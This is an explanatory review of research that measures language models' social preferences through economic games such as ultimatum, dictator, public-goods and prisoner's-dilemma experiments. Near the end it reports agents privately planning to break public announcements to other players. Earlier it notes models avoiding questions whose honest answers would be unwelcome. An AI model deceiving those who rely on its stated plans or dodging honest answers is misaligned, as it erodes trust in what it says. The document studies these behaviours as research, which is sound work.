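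Language models choose each token by applying a rule of the same form to the scores of all possible tokens. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore treats token scores as utilities, but tests whether they behave like preferences instead of assuming so. For instance, a model that is indifferent between two options and isn't biased towards the one listed first should give each label a probability of one half.

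Precision also depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses, a setting in most models that controls how random their output is. Lowering the temperature makes choices more predictable without changing which option scores highest, so an estimate of precision describes a model at a particular temperature.

We can now compare three agents that might each defect once. The table shows how often they would be expected to defect in 20 separate games, and in 20 more in which they know that their partner will cooperate:

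| Agent | α and β | Belief p | Precision λ | Defections, partner's move unknown | Defections, partner known to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Pessimistic | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

Twenty ordinary games would identify the noisy agent but not distinguish the selfish one from the pessimistic one. A researcher can separate those two by telling the agents that their partner will cooperate. Saying that the partner will defect would be much less useful, because all three would then do better by defecting.

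Each repeat of a game should start in a fresh conversation. If an agent keeps playing the same partner, its beliefs change, and a selfish agent may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. Repeats at a temperature of zero add little because they tend to produce the same answer.

An agent may not believe a researcher who says what its partner will do. Sequential play avoids this problem because the second mover sees its partner's move before choosing, so pessimism about the partner can't explain a defection in response to cooperation. But a second mover that cooperates might be returning a favour instead of avoiding an unequal result, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula has no term for reciprocity. Abels and colleagues use play in three social dilemmas to estimate preferences together with several kinds of error, such as planning only one round ahead.

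### Early estimates from ultimatum games

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to models that are now obsolete. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The sums ranged from $2 to $10, and each model answered every prompt 100 times. Ross and colleagues kept only the six of the nine models that could reliably calculate what both players would earn.

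On average, GPT-4 offered 46% of the money, Claude 2.1 offered 50%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62%. Ross and colleagues concluded that models' choices show more aversion than people's to getting more than the other player, and less aversion to getting less.

The offers are informative, but the estimates of β have two serious problems. First, a selfish proposer that expects the responder to reject low offers will also offer nearly half, so its fear of rejection can be mistaken for guilt. Second, Ross and colleagues calculated β as 1 minus the average share offered, so β falls as offers become more generous, when it should rise. GPT-4 gets a β of 0.54 and the more generous GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.38, while a proposer that offered nothing would get the highest possible score.

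Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) repeated the exercise with Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They also used sums from 2 to 10, repeating each 100 times. They estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542, and compared these with typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. They again inferred β from the average offer, and Ross and colleagues' calculation would give 0.542 for an offer of 45.8%.

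The estimate of α also fits poorly with what Gemma did. According to Corazzini and colleagues, it accepted any positive offer. But an agent with an α of 0.454 would reject an offer of 1 out of 10, because accepting is worth 1 − 0.454 × 8 = −2.6, while a rejection leaves both players with zero. It's safer to conclude from these studies only that the models offered roughly half or more, and that Gemma rarely punished a low offer.

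### Removing the fear of rejection

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, instead uses a version of the dictator game. The model offers the other player a share of a pot and keeps the whole pot if that player refuses. A selfish model should therefore offer nothing, whatever it believes about the other player.

They tested ten open-weight models about 120 times each, varying the size of the pot, the point of view of the prompt and whether the model had to explain itself. Most models made many offers close to half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, which made it impossible to estimate its parameters. Cook and colleagues report logarithms and use α and β the other way round from most papers. Converted to the notation used here, some of their estimates are:

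| Model | α (minds being behind) | β (minds being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Phi 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3 | 0.17 |

Cook and colleagues compare these estimates with a meta-analysis of human experiments whose averages convert to about 0.42 and 0.49. Because of the reversed letters, it isn't clear which average belongs to which parameter. This makes little difference here because eight of the nine models with estimates, all except Llama 4 Maverick, have a β of at least 1.48, well above both averages.

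The direction of this result is more believable than its size. When the agent gives away a dollar, it loses $1 and its lead narrows by $2, so under the formula an even split is best whenever β is above 0.5. Above that point, raising β only changes how much worse the other offers are, so the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 comes from how the offers are scattered around one half. With the fitted values for Phi 4, an even split is about 23 times as likely as offering nothing, but less than twice as likely as offering 40%. A β above 1 also implies that an agent would throw away its own money just to reduce its lead, which the dictator game doesn't let it do.

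The models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that offers of around 40–50% "are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3's was a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both explanations make sense in an ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal leaves the model with the whole pot. If Phi 4's explanation is accurate, some of its apparent dislike of inequality was a mistaken attempt to avoid a rejection that would not have reduced its payoff. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the models drew on knowledge of the research literature as well as on preferences.

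Models may also offer half simply because they do so whenever they have to divide something. As a check, Cook and colleagues ran a game in which the other player chooses which share to take, so even a selfish player does best by offering an even split. The models offered close to half, but this result doesn't rule out a habit, which would produce the same offers in this game and the dictator game. Several models did change their offers in the dictator game when the prompt described their role differently, so a fixed habit can't be the whole explanation.

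### What second movers reveal

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, because some of the choices in their games don't depend on guessing what the partner will do. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs for each and 50 sessions. They asked the model what it would do in either role, including after the other player cooperated or defected, and also asked about its beliefs.

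As the second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the first mover had cooperated and 2% when the first mover had defected. Human subjects in an earlier experiment cooperated 31% and 6% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o's replies to cooperation can't be due to pessimism about the first mover's choice, which it had already seen, and they're too regular to be mostly noise.

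Lu and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula, with an added term for moral rules, to all three games. They estimated α at 0.04 and β at 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for humans. Human benchmarks for α vary a lot. Corazzini and colleagues' range starts at 0.6, so a model with an α of 0.45 would be less envious than the people in that benchmark but more envious than those in Lu and colleagues'.

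We can check the estimate of β by hand. In one set of payoffs, a second mover whose partner had cooperated could take 90 points and leave the partner 10, or choose 45 each. GPT-4o chose 45 each in 90% of cases. Under the formula, the equal split is better if 45 is greater than 90 − 80β, which means β must be above about 0.56. The minimum is lower for the other five sets. So β is probably at least 0.56, but we can't tell from these choices how much higher it might be. To find out, the researchers would need to increase the number of points GPT-4o gives up by choosing the equal split, until it stopped choosing it.

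GPT-4o's cooperation barely changed with the payoffs, while people cooperated more when cooperation paid better. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been following a fixed rule, such as cooperating when possible. That could be right, but a second mover with a β of 0.61 would also have preferred to return cooperation under all six sets of payoffs. Lu and colleagues describe their parameters as a compact summary of behaviour rather than the model's true preferences.

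The results don't extend to all language models either. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, almost never cooperated, although they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. None of the models in these studies is a current frontier model, so the estimates are better evidence about the method than about what today's agents value.

### Do the choices count if nothing is at stake?

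Andreoni and Miller paid their students 10 cents a point, but a language model can't spend its points, so it loses nothing by being generous. One response is to tell the model that its points are worth more money. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a point was worth $0.50, $50 or $5,000, and its behaviour didn't change. This is weak evidence that the points didn't matter to it, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option the Fehr–Schmidt formula ranks highest, and GPT-4o was already cooperating nearly all the time.

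In another response, Wang and colleagues made models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a list of items and one twice as long. Some lists contained tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, while others contained creative tasks, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

Models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both required the same amount of text, so a general preference for short answers can't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

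For longer professional tasks, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money. They argue that this doesn't undermine the design because the models didn't know about the cutoff when they chose. That seems right, since a choice depends on what the model expects to follow from it.

It's less clear that the work is a burden to the model. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens, but concede that this may not capture exertion in a model, if there is such a thing. A model might also avoid long, tedious lists because it is more likely to make mistakes in them. Researchers could test whether having to do the work affects what models choose by offering the same options with and without the work afterwards. If the models chose the same way in both cases, requiring the work would have added little.

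These experiments had no second player, so they provide no evidence about α or β. But a game could use the same idea by having agents rank a set of tasks beforehand, then letting points determine which task each agent has to do next. If agents were less generous than with ordinary points, we should doubt estimates based on points alone. This might not work, because *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tried to use models' preferences to motivate better performance and found no reliable effect.

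How much the objection matters depends on what the estimates are for. An agent that negotiates with its user's money doesn't lose anything itself in a bad deal, so a game in which the model has nothing at stake may still be a reasonable test of how it will behave. The bigger concern is that a model may treat its user's money differently from points in a game.

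## Do preferences measured outside a game predict choices in social dilemmas?

In the most direct test so far, preferences measured outside a game mostly did not predict how language models played. Abels and colleagues gave three models short tests, in which the models divided tokens with a recipient or gave some up for an environmental cause, and then had the same models play three social dilemmas. When given no instructions about goals, the models gave the recipient's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. This does not clearly show that their preferences changed, because the tests and the games differed in several other ways.

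### Three social dilemmas

Each game had two players, the language model and a scripted partner, and lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and simultaneously chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens the agent contributes. Each contributed token returns part of its value to the contributor and part to the partner. With returns of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, an agent that contributes one token loses 0.4 tokens and its partner gains 0.8.

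In the collective-risk dilemma, two players contribute tokens to prevent a loss. If their total falls short of a threshold, both risk losing some of the tokens they kept. Suppose an agent has 10 tokens, the total is 4 tokens short, and missing the threshold carries a 50% chance of losing everything. An agent that contributes nothing keeps 5 tokens on average, while one that covers the gap keeps 6, so even a selfish agent should cover it. If the chance of a loss were 30%, contributing nothing would leave 7 tokens on average, and a selfish agent would take the risk.

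In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number represents how much effort an agent puts into extracting from a shared stock. Extraction earns tokens, but each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and the stock collapses permanently if it falls too low.

Every game also had an environmental outcome, which the prompt reported separately from the players' earnings. In the common-pool game, this outcome was the change in the stock. In the public goods game, contributions helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others. When they harmed it, contributing still helped the partner, so the researchers could separate an agent's concern for its partner from its concern for the environment.

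### From values to moves

Abels and colleagues call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. It combines a formula for what an agent values with five ways in which its moves can depart from the best choice. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, the formula is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + e × environmental outcome.

The weight m applies to both players' payoffs, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. The weight q measures aversion to inequality, and a negative q describes an agent that likes inequality. The weight e applies to the environment. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this one treats being ahead of the partner the same as being behind.

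For an agent that values only payoffs, contributing a token in the public goods example is worth −0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a, which simplifies to 1.2a − 0.4. In the last round, it should contribute everything if a is above one third and nothing if a is below that.

The other five parameters describe how the agent turns its values into moves:

| Parameter | What it would look like in play |
|---|---|
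| Precision | A precise agent nearly always picks the best contribution; an imprecise one often picks a somewhat worse one |
| Discounting | The agent extracts heavily now because it gives later rounds less weight |
| One-step planning | On some moves, the agent ignores later rounds altogether |
| Repetition | The agent contributes 5 again because it contributed 5 last time |
| Lapses | Now and then, the agent picks any number from 0 to 10, however bad |

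Planning matters most when the partner responds to the agent. Suppose the public goods example lasts two rounds and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. Contributing 10 in the first round costs the agent 4 tokens, but the partner then contributes 10 in the second, which earns the agent 8. A selfish agent that plans ahead will therefore contribute 10 in the first round and nothing in the second. A selfish agent that considers only the current round will contribute nothing in either. One that discounts the future will contribute in the first round only if it values second-round tokens at more than half as much as first-round tokens. A researcher who ignored planning would probably mistake the planning agent's first contribution for generosity.

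Abels and colleagues estimate the parameters from the observed moves. For each combination of parameter values, they calculate how probable those moves would have been. They favour combinations that make the moves likely, starting from the assumption that agents plan well and choose precisely. A low contribution can still have several explanations, so the method produces a range of plausible values for each weight.

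### The tests and the scenarios

The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all open-weight and small enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware. The 15 tests contained 220 choices. In some tests, the model split money with a passive recipient, as in the dictator game or Andreoni and Miller's budgets. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and giving them up, either to an environmental non-profit or to retire European emission permits.

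One of the tests, the social value orientation slider, has six items with nine possible allocations each. Researchers average what the subject keeps and gives, and convert the averages into an angle:

SVO = arctan((average given − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

Averages of 80 kept and 80 given produce an angle of 45 degrees, meaning equal concern for both people, while averages of 90 kept and 50 given produce 0 degrees, meaning no concern for the other person. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) scores language models using the probability of every allocation, which gives a distribution of angles. A single average could make a model that switches between selfish and generous allocations look consistently moderate.

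Abels and colleagues fitted the same formula to the test choices, keeping only precision and lapses as sources of error because the tests had no later rounds. The weights from the tests and the games are therefore on the same scale.

Each game had 500 generated scenarios, which varied the number of rounds, the returns, the starting inequality and the partner's behaviour. Of these, 100 were run ten times and the rest once, making 1,400 plays of each game for every combination of model and instructions. Some partners contributed a fixed amount, some copied the agent's last move, and some punished a low contribution by contributing nothing for a round. The prompt included the partner's rule, which largely removes the problem of pessimism described in the previous section, because the agent can work out what its partner will do.

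### Default preferences shift between tests and games

In the control condition, the prompt gave no goals, so the estimates describe default preferences:

| | Tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on payoffs (a) | About half | Close to zero in all three |
| Environment (e) | High for every model | Lower; close to zero in the common-pool game |
| Inequality (q) | Close to zero | Close to zero |

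The weights must add up to 1, so a lower weight on the environment leaves more for the other two. Here nearly all of it went to payoffs, so the fall in the environment weight and the rise in the payoff weight aren't separate findings. The partner's share isn't part of that sum, and its fall from about half to almost nothing is the clearer result. Leaving the environment aside, that fall changes the last-round contribution in the public goods example from all 10 tokens to none.

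Different weights can still lead to the same moves, so Abels and colleagues used the weights from the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game. For every model and every game, the agent's own payoff was higher than predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where both earned a lot and left their partners with little. Gemma showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

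Using only final rounds was a good choice because the agent has no future to plan for. The partner's rule also doesn't depend on the agent's current move, so the agent can't be contributing less because of how the partner might respond. Noise can't explain the whole gap either. Random errors would raise an agent's payoff when the tests predict a low one, but not to the levels Muse and Qwen reached.

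Partners earned more in the other two games, even though the models gave almost no weight to partners' payoffs there either. Preventing a collective loss protects both players, and holding back in the common-pool game can raise the agent's own earnings by reducing crowding. Cooperative choices in these games may therefore reflect only self-interest.

### How closely agents follow assigned preferences

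Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 personas, each describing a different balance of priorities in ordinary language. One cared only about its own payoff, one cared equally about both players' payoffs, and one wanted the largest possible gap between them. Another was indifferent to everything, so it had no target weights and the researchers left it out of the comparisons below.

The weights inferred from the models' choices followed the other 23 personas closely. The correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. But many of the targets were extreme, and a correlation can be high when a model distinguishes "not at all" from "only this" and little in between. The average estimates show where the models lost precision:

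| Weight | Target | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Payoffs (m) | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| Payoffs (m) | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| Payoffs (m) | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Environment (e) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |

In the games, personas that gave payoffs a third of the weight had nearly the same average estimate as personas that gave them half. The personas also differed in other ways, so some individual pairs may be easier to tell apart. Still, a user who wants an agent to make a fine trade-off probably shouldn't rely on describing that trade-off in words.

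The last two rows of the table also help to explain the control condition. When the persona gave the environment no weight, the average weight estimated from the tests was still 0.209. The tests seem to lead agents to give tokens to environmental causes whatever the instructions, which could account for part of the high default weight on the environment. Personas that gave others no weight had an estimate of 0.009, so there is no similar bias towards the recipient. The tests are therefore a less likely explanation for the gap in concern for the partner.

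A persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.945 in the tests, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in that game, but its rules could also explain the drop. If the stock is at its maximum of 25 and 10 units regrow each round, the players can extract up to 10 units between them and the stock will be full again. An agent that cares only about the environment then has no reason to prefer an effort of 0 to an effort of 10, as long as its partner extracts nothing. If it chooses to earn some tokens, its estimated weight on payoffs will be above zero. Re-estimating the weights using only moves that affect the stock would show how much of the drop this explains.

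The departures from the targets weren't just estimation error. Abels and colleagues' model predicted moves in new scenarios better when they let the weights differ from the targets than when they fixed the weights at the targets and refitted only the five error parameters. It also predicted better than a model that fitted the weights but assumed near-perfect planning and choice.

Other studies also find that assigned preferences affect play. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave players an SVO angle in Port of Mars, a game in which they can invest in a shared settlement or pursue points of their own. The slightly competitive player, at −15 degrees, averaged 10 points, and the player at 60 degrees averaged 4. In trust games, a sender passes money to a second player, who can return some of it. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) found in *Social preferences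 with unstable interactive reasoning* that ChatGPT-4 still sent 23% of its money in a single game when told to be selfish. A selfish sender can do this in the hope of getting more back. The second player's choice is easier to interpret because, at least in a single game, nobody moves after it. In that role, Claude returned almost nothing when told to be selfish.

Personas don't always control behaviour this well. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, personas made models' self-reports more stable across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports. Abels and colleagues' personas may have worked better because they named the outcomes the agent would have to trade off, whereas a general character sketch leaves the model to work out what the character would do.

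### One game as a guide to another

Play in one game may predict play in another better than the tests do. Abels and colleagues found that weights inferred from one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the personas' target weights did, and sometimes more strongly. The weights from the tests usually correlated less strongly, particularly for payoffs and the environment.

They also used every parameter fitted in one game to predict moves in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a planner that knew the persona's target weights and almost always chose the best move. The transferred fits usually matched or beat the planner's accuracy. The exceptions were transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen, and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best for all three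 models, perhaps because that game shares a feature with each of the others: contributing has an immediate cost, and too little restraint can cause a sudden loss.

This is useful evidence that the fits capture something general, but it doesn't show that what they capture is a preference. The transferred fits included the error parameters as well as the weights, so some of their success could come from capturing how noisy or repetitive a model is. The benchmark planner was also easy to beat on measures of probability, because it put almost all its probability on one move. And the three games had the same range of moves, the same kind of partner and a similar story about a community, so their results may agree partly because the games are alike. It would be fairer to fit the tests and one game separately, then compare how well each fit predicts individual moves in a second game.

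### What else differed between the tests and the games

The model may have shown less concern for others in the games than in the tests because the other party was different. In the tests, it divided tokens with a passive recipient. In the games, it played with a partner whose rule it could read in the prompt, such as contributing 3 tokens every round. A model might reasonably give less weight to the payoff of a partner that behaves like a program. Abels and colleagues print the personas in full but not the prompts for the tests and games, so their paper doesn't show how they described the recipient or the partner to the model.

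With personas that instructed them to care only about others, the models gave the scripted partner 0.929 of the weight on payoffs, so they could evidently act in its interest. But those instructions already established that other people's payoffs mattered, so the result doesn't show whether a model would give weight to this partner's payoffs without them. Experiments could test this by having the recipient in the dictator game follow a rule disclosed to the model, or by telling the model in the games that a person will receive the partner's tokens.

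The models may also have given less to partners who weren't generous themselves. The formula has no term for reciprocity, and some of the scripted partners contributed nothing in any round. An agent that cooperates only with cooperative partners, as GPT-4o did in the previous section, would seem to have little concern for others when its moves are averaged over both kinds of partner. Reciprocity probably isn't the full explanation, since estimates close to zero suggest that the models gave little to generous partners too. Separate estimates for each kind of partner would show how much reciprocity explains.

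The environmental comparison has a similar weakness. In the tests, tokens went to an organisation or were used to retire emission permits, whereas the environmental outcome in the games was a number in experimental units with no fixed physical meaning. A model could prefer lower emissions and still be indifferent to that number.

The amount of reasoning may also have differed, since the paper's supplement lists low reasoning effort for the tests but gives no setting for the games. This could matter because the reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' study rarely cooperated. The agent also had to weigh more things at once in the games, and Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the prompt presents them.

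They also acknowledge that they used one description for each game and one wording for each persona, so the estimates might change with different wording. Another limit they acknowledge is that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't separate them uniquely. That problem is less serious for the control condition, where the final-round result doesn't depend on planning, than for the exact weights in the persona conditions. The safest conclusion is that these tests are a poor guide to how the three models play these games by default. It is still unclear whether the same model cares about others in one setting and not in the other.

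### Asking a role-playing agent what its character will do

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, instead asked models directly for predictions about characters in a trust game, then compared these with how the models played those characters. The models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2 27B, are now outdated. Each played a first mover with $10 to keep or send, and any money it sent tripled before reaching the second player.

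Most of the questions were about groups of people. For example, the prompt cast the model as a researcher and had it rank age groups by how trusting they are, or estimate how many dollars each group would send. In the terms used here, the answers are beliefs about people, not preferences. Mannekote and colleagues then had the models play 50 characters and checked whether the same groups sent more. The median rank correlations over nine attributes, such as age and political views, were:

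| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Telling the models about the game didn't make their predictions more accurate. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking for dollar amounts gives better rankings, but the medians don't support this as a general rule, since the smaller Llama model's median fell to zero. Asking for dollar amounts also made the models exaggerate the differences between groups. For openness to experience, the predicted share of variation explained by the trait was off by 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

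Even the high correlations are weak evidence. US citizenship had only two categories, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1, and guessing would give 1 half the time. Three other attributes had only three categories each.

Putting a model's own rankings into the prompt before it played had mixed effects. The correlation between rankings and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues instead supplied slightly altered rankings, the correlations were only 0.30 for the larger Llama model, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. The Llama models' play therefore matched their own rankings better than those supplied by researchers, which is a problem for simulating populations that differ from the model's expectations.

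In a second experiment, the models predicted what a single character would send over six rounds to a partner that returned at most $1, $3 or $5. For most combinations of model and partner, the predictions got worse for later rounds. Some were also poorly reasoned. Against the partner that returned at most $1, one model predicted that the character would send nothing in the first round and $3 in the second, to test the partner and perhaps get more back later. But the prompt had stated the partner's limit, so sending $3 would lose at least $2.

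The printed prompts for forecasting and playing also give different information. The forecasting prompt describes the partner's rule, while the playing prompt gives only the history of earlier rounds. A player could learn the rule from that history but couldn't know it in the first round. Some of the mismatch between forecasts and play might therefore disappear if both prompts contained the same facts.

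### General questionnaires do worse than specific ones

Personality questionnaires are further removed from the choices they are supposed to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared the Big Five, which measure broad traits such as agreeableness, with questions about the specific behaviour in a task. The tests covered 11 models, and each model answered the questions in the same conversation as the task:

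| Task | Correlation with behaviour, specific questions |
|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 |

The strongest Big Five correlations for these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations with the Big Five, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from what psychologists would expect. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found weak or absent links between agreeableness and sycophancy, and between self-regulation and risk-taking.

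*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) asked 24 models how altruistic they were and then gave them forced choices between altruistic and selfish options. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% of the scale and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. A rating and a share of choices are different units, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure how much the models overstated their altruism. It would be fairer to check whether the models that rate themselves highest also make the most altruistic choices.

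None of these tasks was a social dilemma. The results suggest asking about the behaviour itself rather than about character, but even that may not be enough. Abels and colleagues used tests about dividing tokens, which is close to what the games involved, yet the tests predicted the final rounds badly. They also ran the tests and games in separate conversations, which may have weakened the match between the two.

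### Contributions that benefit nobody

All of these comparisons assume that moves in a game reflect some preference. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found moves that are hard to explain by any plausible preference. Six players started with 40 units each and played a collective-risk game of ten rounds, contributing 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If their total contributions fell short of 120 units, or 20 per player, all players lost their savings with a probability stated in the prompt.

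When the probability of loss is zero, missing the target has no consequences and contributed units disappear, so a contribution helps no one. Yet when copies of the same model played together, four of the five models still contributed. A group that pays equal shares loses half its money. Concern for others can't explain these contributions, and a dislike of being ahead could explain them only if the agent would destroy its own money to reduce its lead.

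The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Four of them contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, although the group does better on average by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50%. In separate calls that didn't affect the game, Huynh and colleagues also asked the first player whether the average payoff was higher from contributing an equal share and reaching the target or from contributing nothing and missing it. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions barely changed.

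Those answers express beliefs about payoffs, so they don't contradict the models' preferences. An agent can know which option pays more and still want another. Huynh and colleagues came closer to testing this by telling the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. Most models then contributed less at zero risk, so the instruction could change their behavior. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk, as an agent following the instruction should. The researchers asked the payoff questions only under the original prompt. Asking them under the selfish instruction too would show whether the other four models misjudged the payoffs or judged them correctly but didn't act on them.

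## Do agents act as they announce they will?

In the experiments above, tests outside a game predicted agents' moves poorly. An announcement inside the game should in principle predict them better, because the agent names the move it is about to make. But the other players also read the announcement, so the agent may word it to influence what they do. An agent's private answer to a researcher about what it wants may be inaccurate or lean towards what sounds good, but it can't win the agent anything in the game. Public announcements and claims made in bargaining are therefore weaker evidence of a preference than private answers.

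### When cheap talk carries information

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send, aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) summarise the theory in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Cheap talk can be informative if the players' interests are close enough, but it can also end in "babbling", where the messages carry no information and everybody has good reason to ignore them.

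The prisoner's dilemma favours babbling, because selfish and generous agents both have a reason to announce cooperation.

In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. A player that plans an effort of 2 earns 2 as long as nobody does less. It would earn no more if the others chose 5, so it has nothing to gain by overstating its plans, and the others can reasonably believe it. Repeating the game may also make announcements credible, because players can stop believing someone who has misled them.

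### Separating the plan from the announcement

In a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating its intended move, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then announced their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. After all five had made their announcements, they chose their actual moves in private.

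After each round, the agents saw what every agent had announced, done and earned, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next planning prompt included these ratings, so agents could build a reputation.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish minus an equal share of the bill |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | $10 for going if at most two go, −$5 if more do; $0 at home |
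| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish | Own catch, or nothing if the group catches more than 15 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | $0 for volunteers; $1 for the rest if anyone volunteers, −$5 if nobody does |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5 | Three times the lowest effort minus twice one's own |

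The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts instructed them to maximise their own payout, so the experiment tested how agents pursue an assigned preference, not which preferences they have by default.

### How often agents broke their word

In the first set of groups, all five agents ran on the same model. The table gives the share of announcements that the agents broke, based on about 1,000 moves per cell. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that the agents had already planned privately, calculated from Shi and colleagues' published breakdown.

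| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.2% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

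None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. All three kept their word fairly often in Weakest Link, as the theory suggests, but Llama kept its word most often in the Tragedy of the Commons, where an agent that plans a large catch has an incentive to persuade the others to catch less.

Where agents broke their word most often, they had nearly always planned to. The share of breaks that were planned was low for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma (4.5%) and El Farol, and for Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons, though Shi and colleagues name only the first of these as an exception.

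In the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol, an agent's best move depends on what the others will do. An agent might sincerely announce that it will volunteer, hear two others say the same, and decide that it isn't needed. It then breaks its word because its beliefs have changed, even though its preferences haven't. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke its word rose from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last, which Shi and colleagues interpret as learning to free-ride. If so, the strategy worked badly, because the average payoff fell from −$0.12 to −$1.53, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in roughly a third of the final rounds.

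The break rate also does not measure the size or direction of the change. An agent that announces a catch of three fish is counted as breaking its announcement whether it takes two or five. This makes the rates harder to interpret in the three games with numerical choices than in the other three.

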